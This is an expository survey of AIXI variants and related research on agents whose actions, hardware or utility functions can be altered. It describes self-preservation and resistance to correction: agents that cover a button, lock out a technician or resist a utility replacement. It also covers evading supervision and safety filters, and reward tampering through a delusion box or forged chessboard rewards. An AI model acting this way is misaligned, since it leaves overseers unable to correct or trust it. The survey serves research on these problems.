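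An agent with the reality check behaves exactly like one without it as long as nothing interferes with its actions. Hardened and trusting AIXI also behave identically in that case, which is why the standard theory never required a choice between them. In the hot room, a robot with the reality check would freeze after the first flipped bit, because it would treat its real history as impossible. Hardened AIXI makes the same comparison but continues with a corrected history.

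Alexander and colleagues studied environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other circumstances. In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of the turns. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and not pushing it gives −1. On the other turns, the agent gets −1 if it would have pushed a button had there been one, and 1 otherwise. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn, and never pushing averages 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps. To do well here, the agent must consider how it would respond to things it hasn't seen. Hardened AIXI reruns its policy only on percepts it remembers, so recomputing its past gives it no special help.

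Hardened AIXI has two parts of a self-model. It can run its own policy on its past, and it can learn in detail how a certain chip interferes with its body. But it can't combine them, because it has no hypothesis in which the chip runs the policy. Wyeth accepts that the agent can't literally believe its choices depend on its brain. It would also never suspect that it was a computer program just from learning that computers exist, since it learns about its hardware only when its choices fail. If a self-model requires a belief that represents the hardware computing the agent's choices, hardened AIXI doesn't have one. But it knows more about itself than Hutter's original agent does, and the answer to the anvil problem depends on that knowledge.

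### Thinking that makes heat

So far the interference has come from outside, but heavy computation can also disturb the processor running it. Soares used heat to illustrate what theories like AIXI leave out. In the "Heating Up" game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a very large calculation, and if a thermometer detects that the agent is too hot, the prizes are destroyed and the agent gets nothing. Soares argued that the standard framework can't represent this game because its environments respond only to the agent's actions, and the heat comes from the computation behind them.

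Soares also announced the paper in a forum post, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015). A reader there asked why the agent couldn't simply use heat sensors to learn which actions went with which temperatures. Soares replied that the framework has no channel through which heat passes from the agent to the environment. He added that even with one, AIXI*tl* would almost certainly fail, because it can't consider limiting its computation for a few steps.

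Wyeth doesn't think the example is very good. If an approximation of AIXI controls what its processor computes, it will learn the effects of heavy computation, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If it doesn't control this, the test is unfair, though with experience of similar situations it could still predict that it will overheat.

Both seem partly right. An agent that has lost a few boxes can learn to take one prize and leave, without any theory of why the others burned. The way to win ten prizes might be to calculate slowly, but AIXI*tl* can't plan to do this because how long it thinks is not one of its actions.

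Wyeth proposes a harder version, in which overheating makes the processor produce decisions the agent didn't intend. This is like the radiation room, except that the agent's own computation causes the interference. AIXI wouldn't learn to expect these decisions, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them. Hardened AIXI could learn to avoid situations that tend to end in overheating. But the corruption function depends only on actions and percepts, so the agent could learn about the heat from its own computation only through what it did and perceived at the time.

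### Mistakes and corrections

Ordinary learning algorithms divide in much the same way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They proved that what a method does when something changes its actions depends on which equation it solves.

Q-learning, one of the most common methods, estimates the value of a situation by assuming that the agent will take the best action there. In the hot room the best action is to pull the correct lever, so Q-learning values the room at 1 (leaving discounting aside) and the agent goes in. Trusting AIXI makes the same mistake, largely because it also assumes that the best action will be taken. Langlois and Everitt note that such agents "will also not detect and avoid self damage."

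Other methods, such as evolution strategies, try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most. Policies that enter the room average 0.2 and policies that stay outside average 0.5, so an agent trained this way learns to stay outside. If nine choices in ten came out reversed, it would learn to choose the wrong lever on purpose, as hardened AIXI does.

With Sarsa, a method that learns the value of the policy it is following, a single term in the program can determine whether the robot learns to protect itself. The robot stays outside the room if Sarsa estimates the room's value from the levers the robot actually pulls, but goes in if Sarsa uses the levers the policy would have chosen.

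Langlois and Everitt also see an advantage in Q-learning's failure to account for interference. Sometimes the interference is a person grabbing the wheel before a self-driving car leaves the road. Q-learning won't learn to prevent this, because it behaves as if nobody overrode its actions. An agent that adapts to interference may learn to hide from its supervisor or disable the off switch. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the automatic filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

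Hardened AIXI has the same problem because it adapts. If a supervisor overrides 40% of the robot's choices in a certain room, and each override lowers its reward as much as a flipped bit did, the robot will avoid the room or find choices that the supervisor changes into the ones it wanted. The corruption function doesn't distinguish between a correction and a stray particle, so if the designers want the agent to accept corrections but avoid stray particles, its rewards have to reflect the difference.

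## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI keeps returning to the hot room because it plans its future actions but never predicts them. Hardened AIXI avoids this by recomputing its past choices. A more direct remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions as well, so that it can use its record to learn when it tends to misbehave.

The simplest way for an agent to predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff's theory, which can predict any sequence of symbols, to its whole history of actions and percepts. AIXI uses the theory only to predict percepts and takes the actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the agent that predicts both, which they call joint AIXI, and found that it has problems of its own.

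### Joint AIXI

In joint AIXI's hypothesis class, each program produces actions as well as percepts. The weighted sum of all these programs is Solomonoff's universal distribution. After a history $h$, if the agent is considering an action $a$, it gives the percept $e$ the probability

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}\;\nu_i(e \mid ha)$$

where $w_i$ is the prior weight of program $i$, $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it gives to the whole history followed by $a$, and $\nu_i(e \mid ha)$ is the probability it then gives to $e$. The fraction is the program's current weight. In AIXI, this weight depends only on how well the program predicted the percepts, but here it also depends on how well the program predicted the actions. Because the fraction includes $a$, the agent even treats the choice it is about to make as evidence about the world.

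Predicting its own actions changes what the agent can learn about Armstrong's button, which swaps its 1s and 0s. Suppose technicians hold the button down on half of all steps, in no particular pattern, and the agent sees the button before it acts. A program that ignores the button can do no better than treat each action as a coin toss, which halves its weight at every step. Another program uses 40 extra bits to describe a Grue-making machine with a switch, and predicts every action correctly. The two programs have equal weight after 40 steps, and after 60 the second has about a million times the weight of the first. In AIXI, those correct predictions would not have raised the second program's relative weight.

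But joint AIXI still has no reason to guard the button, even though it has learned how the button affects its actions. Like AIXI, it plans by assuming that it will take the best action at every later step, so it expects to keep making Grues whether or not someone presses the button.

### When the percept copies the action

Joint AIXI may also be worse than AIXI at learning simple rules. Suppose the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. If the program for this rule is 20 bits long, AIXI gives the entire sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least $2^{-20}$, however long the sequence is. AIXI can therefore give the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

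Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. The probability it gives to the next percept copying the action never settles near one. No program can generate this sequence of actions, so an adversary would have to choose it.

Wyeth and Hutter can fix this in deterministic environments by normalising the predictions. The universal distribution is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Normalising means dividing each probability by their total. If the agent gives the correct percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, the normalised probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictions converge to the truth whenever the history and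 the latest action determine the next percept, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

The copying rule is deterministic, so both theorems apply to it. Together they show that the remaining doubt comes from the missing probability, because the wrong percept's probability becomes negligible compared with the right one's. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as the chance of death. On that interpretation, joint AIXI could keep suspecting that it was about to die in a world that cannot harm it.

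Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation would work for environments that involve chance, such as a lever that gives a reward 60% of the time, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the bad sequence of actions itself. Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything about its actions, so they assumed it would choose that sequence. For the same reason, the positive theorem covers only percepts and doesn't show that joint AIXI would learn to predict its own actions, which an agent needs to do in the hot room.

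They mention a variant that learns at least as well as AIXI, up to a constant factor, because it updates each program's weight on percepts alone. But this variant would again give no credit to the program that describes the switch.

### Self-AIXI

Programs such as MuZero, which plays board games, search through possible future moves and train a neural network to predict what the search will choose, so that later searches need less computation. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues wanted a theory of this process, and in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) they described an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces the search entirely with predictions of its own behaviour.

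Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment, $\xi$, and another about its own policy, $\zeta$. After a history $h$, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$ is the total discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI takes a maximum at every future step, while Self-AIXI takes only one, at the present step, and averages over its own later actions. If its choice is better than $\zeta$ predicted, the better choice goes into its history and $\zeta$ learns to expect more like it. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

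Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but the proof needs two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies in $\zeta$. They leave finding a suitable class of policies to future work. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that it would not do much worse after an unusual action than after the actions it normally takes. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases, but Wyeth objects that the second assumption essentially assumes the conclusion.

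### Reflective oracles

The first assumption is hard to satisfy because an agent that can predict its own action can also contradict the prediction. For example, a machine could query a predictor about whether it is more likely to print A than B, and then print the letter predicted to be less likely. A predictor that always gives this machine the same answer will always be wrong.

A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that consult the oracle themselves. If asked whether a machine will print A with probability greater than $p$, it answers yes if the true probability is greater and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the two are equal. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows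 how this works for the contrary machine. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the machine prints A half the time. Its probability of printing A is then exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

An agent can use such questions to find any probability to any accuracy. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within a thousandth. If a machine might never print anything, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible symbols, so the agent's predictions always add up to 1. The agent can no longer represent death as missing probability, but it can still expect zero reward forever, which has the same effect on its choices.

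Wyeth and colleagues prove that a machine with a reflective oracle can run a version of Self-AIXI whose mixture $\zeta$ covers every policy such a machine can run. This satisfies the first assumption. Environments can use the same oracle, so the agent can also consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but an ordinary program can approximate some of them increasingly well, although there is no way to tell how close its answers are at any point.

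### Self-reflective AIXI

In July 2025 Wyeth combined these ideas in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it predicts actions and percepts together, but it uses a reflective oracle and plans only one step ahead. At step $t$, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma_i r_i \,\Big|\, h a\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is its discount. The expectation covers the agent's later actions as well as its percepts, so the agent doesn't assume that it will control them.

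Unlike joint AIXI, this agent has a reason to guard Armstrong's button. Suppose it has 100 Grues, ten steps count towards its utility, and a technician is about to press the button and hold it down. The agent can cover the button now, but it would use up a turn in which it could have made a Grue.

| Agent | Expected utility if it makes a Grue now | Expected utility if it covers the button |
|---|---|---|
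| AIXI | 1,055 | 1,045 |
| Self-reflective AIXI | 965 | 1,045 |

AIXI expects to make a Grue at every later step whether or not it covers the button, so it treats covering the button as a wasted turn. Self-reflective AIXI has learned from earlier presses that it will destroy Grues while the button is down, so it covers the button.

Self-reflective AIXI's record shows that it pulls the wrong lever on 40% of its visits to the hot room. It predicts that it will keep doing so and stays outside, without having to recompute its past. If the radiation reverses nine choices in ten, hardened AIXI chooses the wrong lever on purpose and gets a reward of 0.8. Self-reflective AIXI learns only that the correct lever gives a reward and that it usually pulls the other one, so it stays outside and gets 0.5.

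Wyeth argues that the agent's estimates of how good its actions are, including the effects of later interference, will converge to the true values. Among other things, this requires that every action always keeps some minimum chance of happening despite the interference. If the interference only gives every choice the same small chance of turning into a different action, the agent then makes the best choice available. If its choices have no effect, they are all equally good.

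Unlike hardened AIXI, self-reflective AIXI can also consider the hypothesis that a certain chip runs its policy. This is still an idealisation, because the chip would need access to an oracle. Both agents need experience of interference before the anvil falls.

### Sink or swim

An agent that doesn't assume it will act well later may refuse a good plan. Wyeth gives an example from the forum user Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island but would much rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

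Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump in and then swim, so it jumps. Self-reflective AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it thinks it has only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, it values jumping at 0.4, so it stays on the island and never finds out that it would have swum.

The same caution keeps the agent out of the hot room, and in that case the agent's record supports the caution. On the island, the agent has no record of what it does in the water, so its decision depends on its prior. Wyeth thinks the trade-off may be unavoidable, because an agent built to trust all its later choices couldn't learn that something will interfere with them.

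Wyeth tried to show that a modest amount of self-trust would be enough. Under the proposed theorem, an agent in a deterministic world should do nearly as well as possible if it assigns a probability of at least $1-\delta$ to the truth about both the world and its own policy, for small enough $\delta$. The idea is that an agent that picks the best action at each step, and expects to keep doing so, will end up with a nearly optimal plan.

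Wyeth has since marked this theorem as broken. The proof replaces the agent's estimate of its future reward with a series of maximums over its later actions, but the agent may underestimate the reward that would follow an action it never takes. In the island example, suppose the agent's policy is to stay, and it is 99% sure of this. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so when the agent considers jumping, it can use only the remaining 1% of its beliefs to predict what it would do next. Based on those beliefs, it may predict that it would sink, and so it stays, as it expected to. Wyeth thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

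Another solution is random exploration. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) modify Self-AIXI so that it picks a random action on a small fraction of steps. They prove that this agent eventually comes close to optimal behaviour if its real policy is in its mixture, without assuming that it is sensible off-policy. On the island, the agent would sooner or later jump by chance and could discover that it can swim.

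Random exploration is as dangerous for these agents as for other agents that try every action. An agent might choose randomly among ten actions on 1% of its steps, with one of those actions always fatal. Even if it never chooses the fatal action deliberately, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends self-prediction to groups of agents that try to predict each other. Each hypothesis describes a universe that includes both the agent's policy and its environment. The paper introduces a new mathematical alternative to reflective oracles and proves that agents using it can predict one another consistently.

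It also proves that a preference for short programs leads an agent to expect similarities between itself and its surroundings. A universe with two similar agents can have a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the program can use the same code for both. An agent can therefore use its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

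The paper's main contributions concern prediction and cooperation, not damage to an agent's hardware, but its argument about similarity might also apply to damage. If an agent sees radiation make an identical robot misbehave, the shortest description of its universe may be one in which radiation affects both robots in the same way. The agent could then learn from another machine's accident, which Bensinger thought AIXI could not do as people can. It would also have to use that lesson when planning. Some agents in the paper plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that, so they could take later malfunctions into account. An agent that plans every future action would ignore those malfunctions, as joint AIXI ignores the button.

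Self-prediction also creates a new obstacle to learning. AIXI may wrongly believe that some action leads to disaster and so never test it. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence may instead believe that any departure from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The paper proves that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs would make that policy the agent's best response. An agent could therefore stick to a policy that slowly ruins its hardware because it believes that changing course would be a sign of something worse.

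### Predicting only the total reward

Kim and Lee mainly study an agent called AIQI, which has no model of its environment and makes no separate predictions of its own actions. For each available action, it predicts the return, the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except when it occasionally explores at random.

AIQI learns from the returns that followed its earlier actions, but each return takes time to complete. If $H$ is 10, the return for an action at step 95 depends on the rewards up to step 104. Kim and Lee therefore give the agent several predictors, which it uses in turn. Each predictor uses only the returns from widely spaced steps, all of which are complete by the time its turn comes.

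They prove that AIQI eventually behaves close to optimally if its hypotheses include the true probabilities of its returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's own actions over the next $H$ steps, so it has the same self-reference problem as Self-AIXI, and a reflective oracle solves it in the same way.

Kim and Lee don't discuss interference with the agent's actions, but their definitions suggest that AIQI would take it into account. The returns that follow entering the hot room already include the rewards for pulling the wrong lever. AIQI would therefore learn to stay outside except when exploring, without any theory of radiation, levers or processors. This fits Langlois and Everitt's finding that a learning method avoids the room if it evaluates what the robot actually does there.

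This inference has limits, because AIQI would miss fatal damage and any harm that came more than $H$ steps after the action that caused it. If $H$ is 10 and touching a cable destroys the agent five steps later, the agent never observes the ten-step return for touching the cable, so it learns only from the times it survived. Kim and Lee's proof of near-optimal behaviour also assumes that the agent carries out its own choices, so it doesn't directly apply when something else can change those choices.

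AIQI can also fail if its history comes from a different policy, as Kim and Lee prove, because it then learns which actions worked well for that policy. If a clumsy operator controlled the robot for its first thousand steps and often made it fall off ladders, AIQI might avoid ladders that it could have climbed safely.

### Learning from past values

All of these agents have unlimited computing power, or an oracle, so they have no reason to consider how a faster or a damaged processor would affect their thinking. *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) starts from that question. It points out that an agent with limited resources can't use them to calculate what it would decide with more, so it can't judge an upgrade by planning ahead step by step. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds that such planning "cannot express damage to the agent" either.

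Hibbard's solution is to have the agent look back at how its past actions turned out. At the current step $t$, it gives the action it took at step $i$ the value

$$\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

where $u(h_j)$ is the utility of the history up to step $j$ and $\gamma$ is the discount. The denominator scales up the total to make up for the steps that haven't happened yet. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations, and looks for the program that best predicts the expanded history. It then takes the action for which this program predicts the highest value.

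Hibbard's agent revises an action's value as it observes more consequences. With a discount of 0.9, an action that immediately brings a utility of 1 has a value of 10 after the first step, but this falls to about 1.5 if the next ten steps bring nothing. An action that brings high utility at first and then cripples the agent will therefore keep a high value only briefly. AIQI avoids such early misjudgements by waiting for the complete return. Hibbard's agent also relies on a single best program, whereas AIXI uses a mixture of programs. Any danger that the single program leaves out therefore has no effect on the choices of Hibbard's agent.

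The program is in effect an approximate model of the agent's own computation, because the values it has to predict depend partly on how well the agent thinks. Hibbard compares this to a finding that chess programs' ratings rise predictably with the number of moves they look ahead, which lets people estimate an improved program's strength before building it. An agent that has been upgraded several times could estimate the value of another upgrade in the same way. The agent avoids the paradoxes of self-prediction because its model of itself is only approximate.

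In the 2015 book, Hibbard proposes to train the agent in three stages. First, a system without goals learns about the world by watching safe substitutes act in it. Next, the designers force upgrades, damage and self-protective actions on the self-modelling agent, so that it learns how each affects the values. The agent may choose its own actions only in the third stage. What it learns from the forced experiences will depend on how the designers combine them. If they make it cover its power button only on days when nobody would have pressed it, it will learn that covering the button has no benefit.

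## Whether an agent keeps an objective it can rewrite

An agent that learns how upgrades and damage affect it may also discover ways to change itself. The most sensitive thing it could change is its objective. A chess program that can edit the code that defines its goal could replace winning with a goal it has already met.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. An agent uses its present utility function to judge every action, including rewriting that function. An agent with a new goal would usually do less for the old one, so the agent has a reason to reject the rewrite. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving agent that takes up burning books at the suggestion of an arsonist. By its original standard, it would have done better to switch itself off. *Rational Agents Have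 Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists even the smaller change of having checkers added to its goals, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Another might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. An agent facing shutdown might accept a partial change to its goals if the alternative is losing all of them.

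The argument assumes that the agent knows a lot about itself. Omohundro expects virtually every system to develop a strong drive to model itself carefully before changing its own code. To reject the arsonist's suggestion, the book-lover has to predict that changing a certain file will make it burn books. An agent that plans as if it will always pursue its present goal can't make this prediction, because it expects to go on caring for books whatever the file contains.

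### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, every action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can always keep its present function.

Their example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether the program uses the command depends on which of three formulas it uses to value its actions:

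$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{new}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{hedonistic}}_{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{ignorant}}_{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{now}}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\text{realistic}}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}(h')\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, and $h'$ is the history after the agent acts and receives a percept. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible percepts, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $V$ is the value of everything that follows. The agent has the utility function $u_{\text{now}}$ when it decides, and its action installs $u_{\text{new}}$. Its policy is $\pi$ now and will be $\pi_{\text{new}}$ after the action.

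A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that it will keep following its present policy. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how it will act after it is altered.

Suppose good play earns the chess program an average of 0.6 units of utility per step and careless play earns 0.1, with a discount of 0.9. The program can make its usual good move and install the easy utility function in the same action. After that it has no reason to play well, so it plays carelessly.

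| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of installing the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10 after discounting, so it installs the easy function. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the present move and then 0.1 per step, so it keeps its utility function.

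Everitt and his coauthors prove a general result for each agent. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the easy function is an optimal policy. For an ignorant agent, two actions that differ only in how they modify the agent always have the same value. If a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

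The proof for realistic agents works by contradiction. Suppose the agent installs a policy that would make a worse move after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a nonzero probability, so installing this policy lowers its expected utility. An optimal agent would therefore have kept the original policy.

This guarantee covers only histories the agent's own choices can produce. The new policy may behave terribly after an action the agent would never take. This does no harm in the theory, but a flipped bit in a real robot could produce such a history.

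### How an ignorant agent changes itself by accident

Of the three, the ignorant agent is closest to one without a self-model. Everitt and colleagues note that dualistic agents are typically ignorant, and AIXI is one example. Its formula adds up the same rewards throughout, so it cannot represent a future in which AIXI has a different objective.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to the modification only when making it brings no immediate loss or gain. If typing the command uses up the chess program's turn and earns it nothing, the value of typing it falls to 5.4, and the program makes a normal move instead. But suppose an unusual string of characters makes a slightly better move, worth 0.7, and also overwrites the utility function. The ignorant agent values this string at $0.7 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.1$ and types it. The string's true value under the original utility function is 1.6.

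The accident can happen without a command. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would account for the lost time and the dented casing, but it would expect to drive just as well afterwards.

Experience could correct this, but only if the agent plans with what it learns. Joint AIXI can learn that a button reverses its actions and still plan as if it will always act well, so it values its actions as if it knew nothing about the button. Hardened AIXI could do better if engineers changed its objective for a few steps and then restored it. After that, it would work out which moves it should have made, see that the board showed careless moves instead, and could learn to avoid the string of characters that came before them. Someone else would have to restore the objective, because the altered agent would have no reason to.

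Everitt and colleagues assume that the realistic agent already knows how each action will modify it. They call learning these effects from experience an important next step. For an agent that starts without a self-model, learning them is the main difficulty.

Ignorance also helps the designers. If they got the utility function wrong and want to replace it, an ignorant agent won't see the replacement as a loss, but a realistic agent will resist it. The realistic agent may resist even changes that the designers planned from the start. If they intend its utility function to improve as it learns what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning so that it keeps its current function. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.

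### The delusion box

An agent can also make its objective easier to satisfy by changing what it perceives, without changing its utility function. Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets it do this. At each step, the agent chooses an action for the world and a program for the box. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything.

A reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1. It does this even before it is sure that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward for behaving honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Behaving honestly is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which allows for perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

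$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For a chess program that earns 0.6 honestly, this is a probability of about 71%.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box could make it appear reached in three, the agent will use the box once the probability of that working exceeds $2^{-7}$ (about 0.8%). A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to print something easy to predict.

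A knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself, so it won't use the box all the time.

Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite their code.

| Agent | What it does with the box | What it does when its code can change |
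|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Sets its reward to 1 | Tries only to keep its code intact |
| Goal-seeking | Shows itself the goal | May look for a safe place to use the box |
| Prediction-seeking | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Tries to survive, though the box hides threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | Avoids using it constantly | Protects its code but keeps investigating |

The reward-seeking agent comes to resemble one whose only goal is to survive. In the case Ring and Orseau analyse, the environment can replace the agent's code with that of a "simpleton", which sets the box to print zero forever. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact and loses that reward otherwise, which is how they define the utility of a survival agent.

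Suppose the agent is planning for the next 100 steps, and a technician will replace its code after 40 unless it locks the door. Locking the door is worth 100 units of reward and leaving it open is worth 40. Playing better chess would add nothing to either total, so the agent plans only to keep the technician out. It can see the technician coming because it needs to forge only its reward and can leave its other observations alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace those observations too, so they can't watch for danger while they use the box.

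The survival result depends on what the replacement code does. If the new code also kept the reward at 1, the original agent would lose nothing and would have no reason to prevent the replacement. Ring and Orseau make the argument for an agent that already knows its environment. They expect, but do not prove, that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues almost the opposite, that a reward-seeking agent may never become superintelligent because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the agent can predict. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents and Everitt's realistic agent predict what any replacement code would do. Standard AIXI doesn't, so it would use the delusion box but might leave the door open for the technician. The paper's claim about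 hardware is too strong, because an agent that has experienced enough power cuts can learn to guard its power supply without modelling itself.

### Protecting the reward or the purpose behind it

A reward-seeking agent that locks out the technician is protecting its objective if that objective is the number it receives, but it is not protecting the objective its designers intended, which was to play chess.

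A realistic agent can still have this problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to report a high reward when the program isn't winning. If the utility function is "the last reward received", a realistic agent values this trick at 10 and honest play at 6, so it will choose the trick and leave its utility function unchanged.

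Omohundro makes the same distinction with a chess robot that stores its number of wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its utility function rewards making that number as large as possible, the robot can increase the number without playing. Omohundro suggests writing the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal, but their agent treats rewards as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn. They call this value reinforcement learning. A forged reward is poor evidence, but the agent might still want to forge one so that it learns a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that meet a condition on its beliefs. This removes the incentive to tamper with the signal without requiring the designers to list every way of tampering.

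### Utility over a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the state of that model. If $q$ is the learned model, $z$ is a possible internal state of it and $h$ is the history, the utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The agent averages utility over every state the world might be in, given what it has perceived. Observations therefore matter only as evidence about the world.

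In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a switch that is randomly set to on or off every four steps. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the next position and 0 otherwise. It can normally see the switch, but it can also use a delusion box to choose what it sees.

If the agent watches the switch, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box all the time, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to show itself successes, but Hibbard's agent doesn't, because its guesses would get worse.

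The agent has to discover that the switch and the picture of it are different things, which it can do by turning the box on for a step or two and then off again. The picture returns to the position it showed before, so something other than the picture must have stored that position. An agent can therefore learn to separate the world from its inputs by experimenting, much as it can learn about power cuts.

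The example works because the environment is partly random. Hibbard notes that if the environment is deterministic, an agent that has learned it perfectly no longer needs to observe it. The agent would then have no particular reason to avoid the delusion box, although using the box wouldn't raise its utility either.

A harder problem is how to define the utility function in terms of a model that the agent has yet to learn. The designers can't specify a variable in that model in advance, so they write a description, such as "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. This is easy in a small world of switches. In Hibbard's more realistic example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must recognise both John Smith and health. The description might match nothing in the model or several things at once. Hibbard assumes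 that the agent has a matching algorithm and that the designers can write descriptions flexible enough for it to use.

An agent can keep its utility function perfectly and still pursue the wrong thing, so much of the original difficulty remains. Suppose a Grue-making agent's model contains both the number of Grues on a shelf and the number on a display beside it, and the two have always agreed. If the utility function refers to the display, the agent will protect the display and may let thieves take the Grues. The agent's model will also change as it learns more, and the utility function's description of its target may come to match something else. The agent's purpose would then change even though nobody had rewritten the utility function.

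Hibbard also proves that an agent of this kind won't rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it doesn't need this tie-breaking rule. They add that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which shows that it does little to rule out accidents. The string of characters worth 6.1 looks like a definite gain to an ignorant agent.

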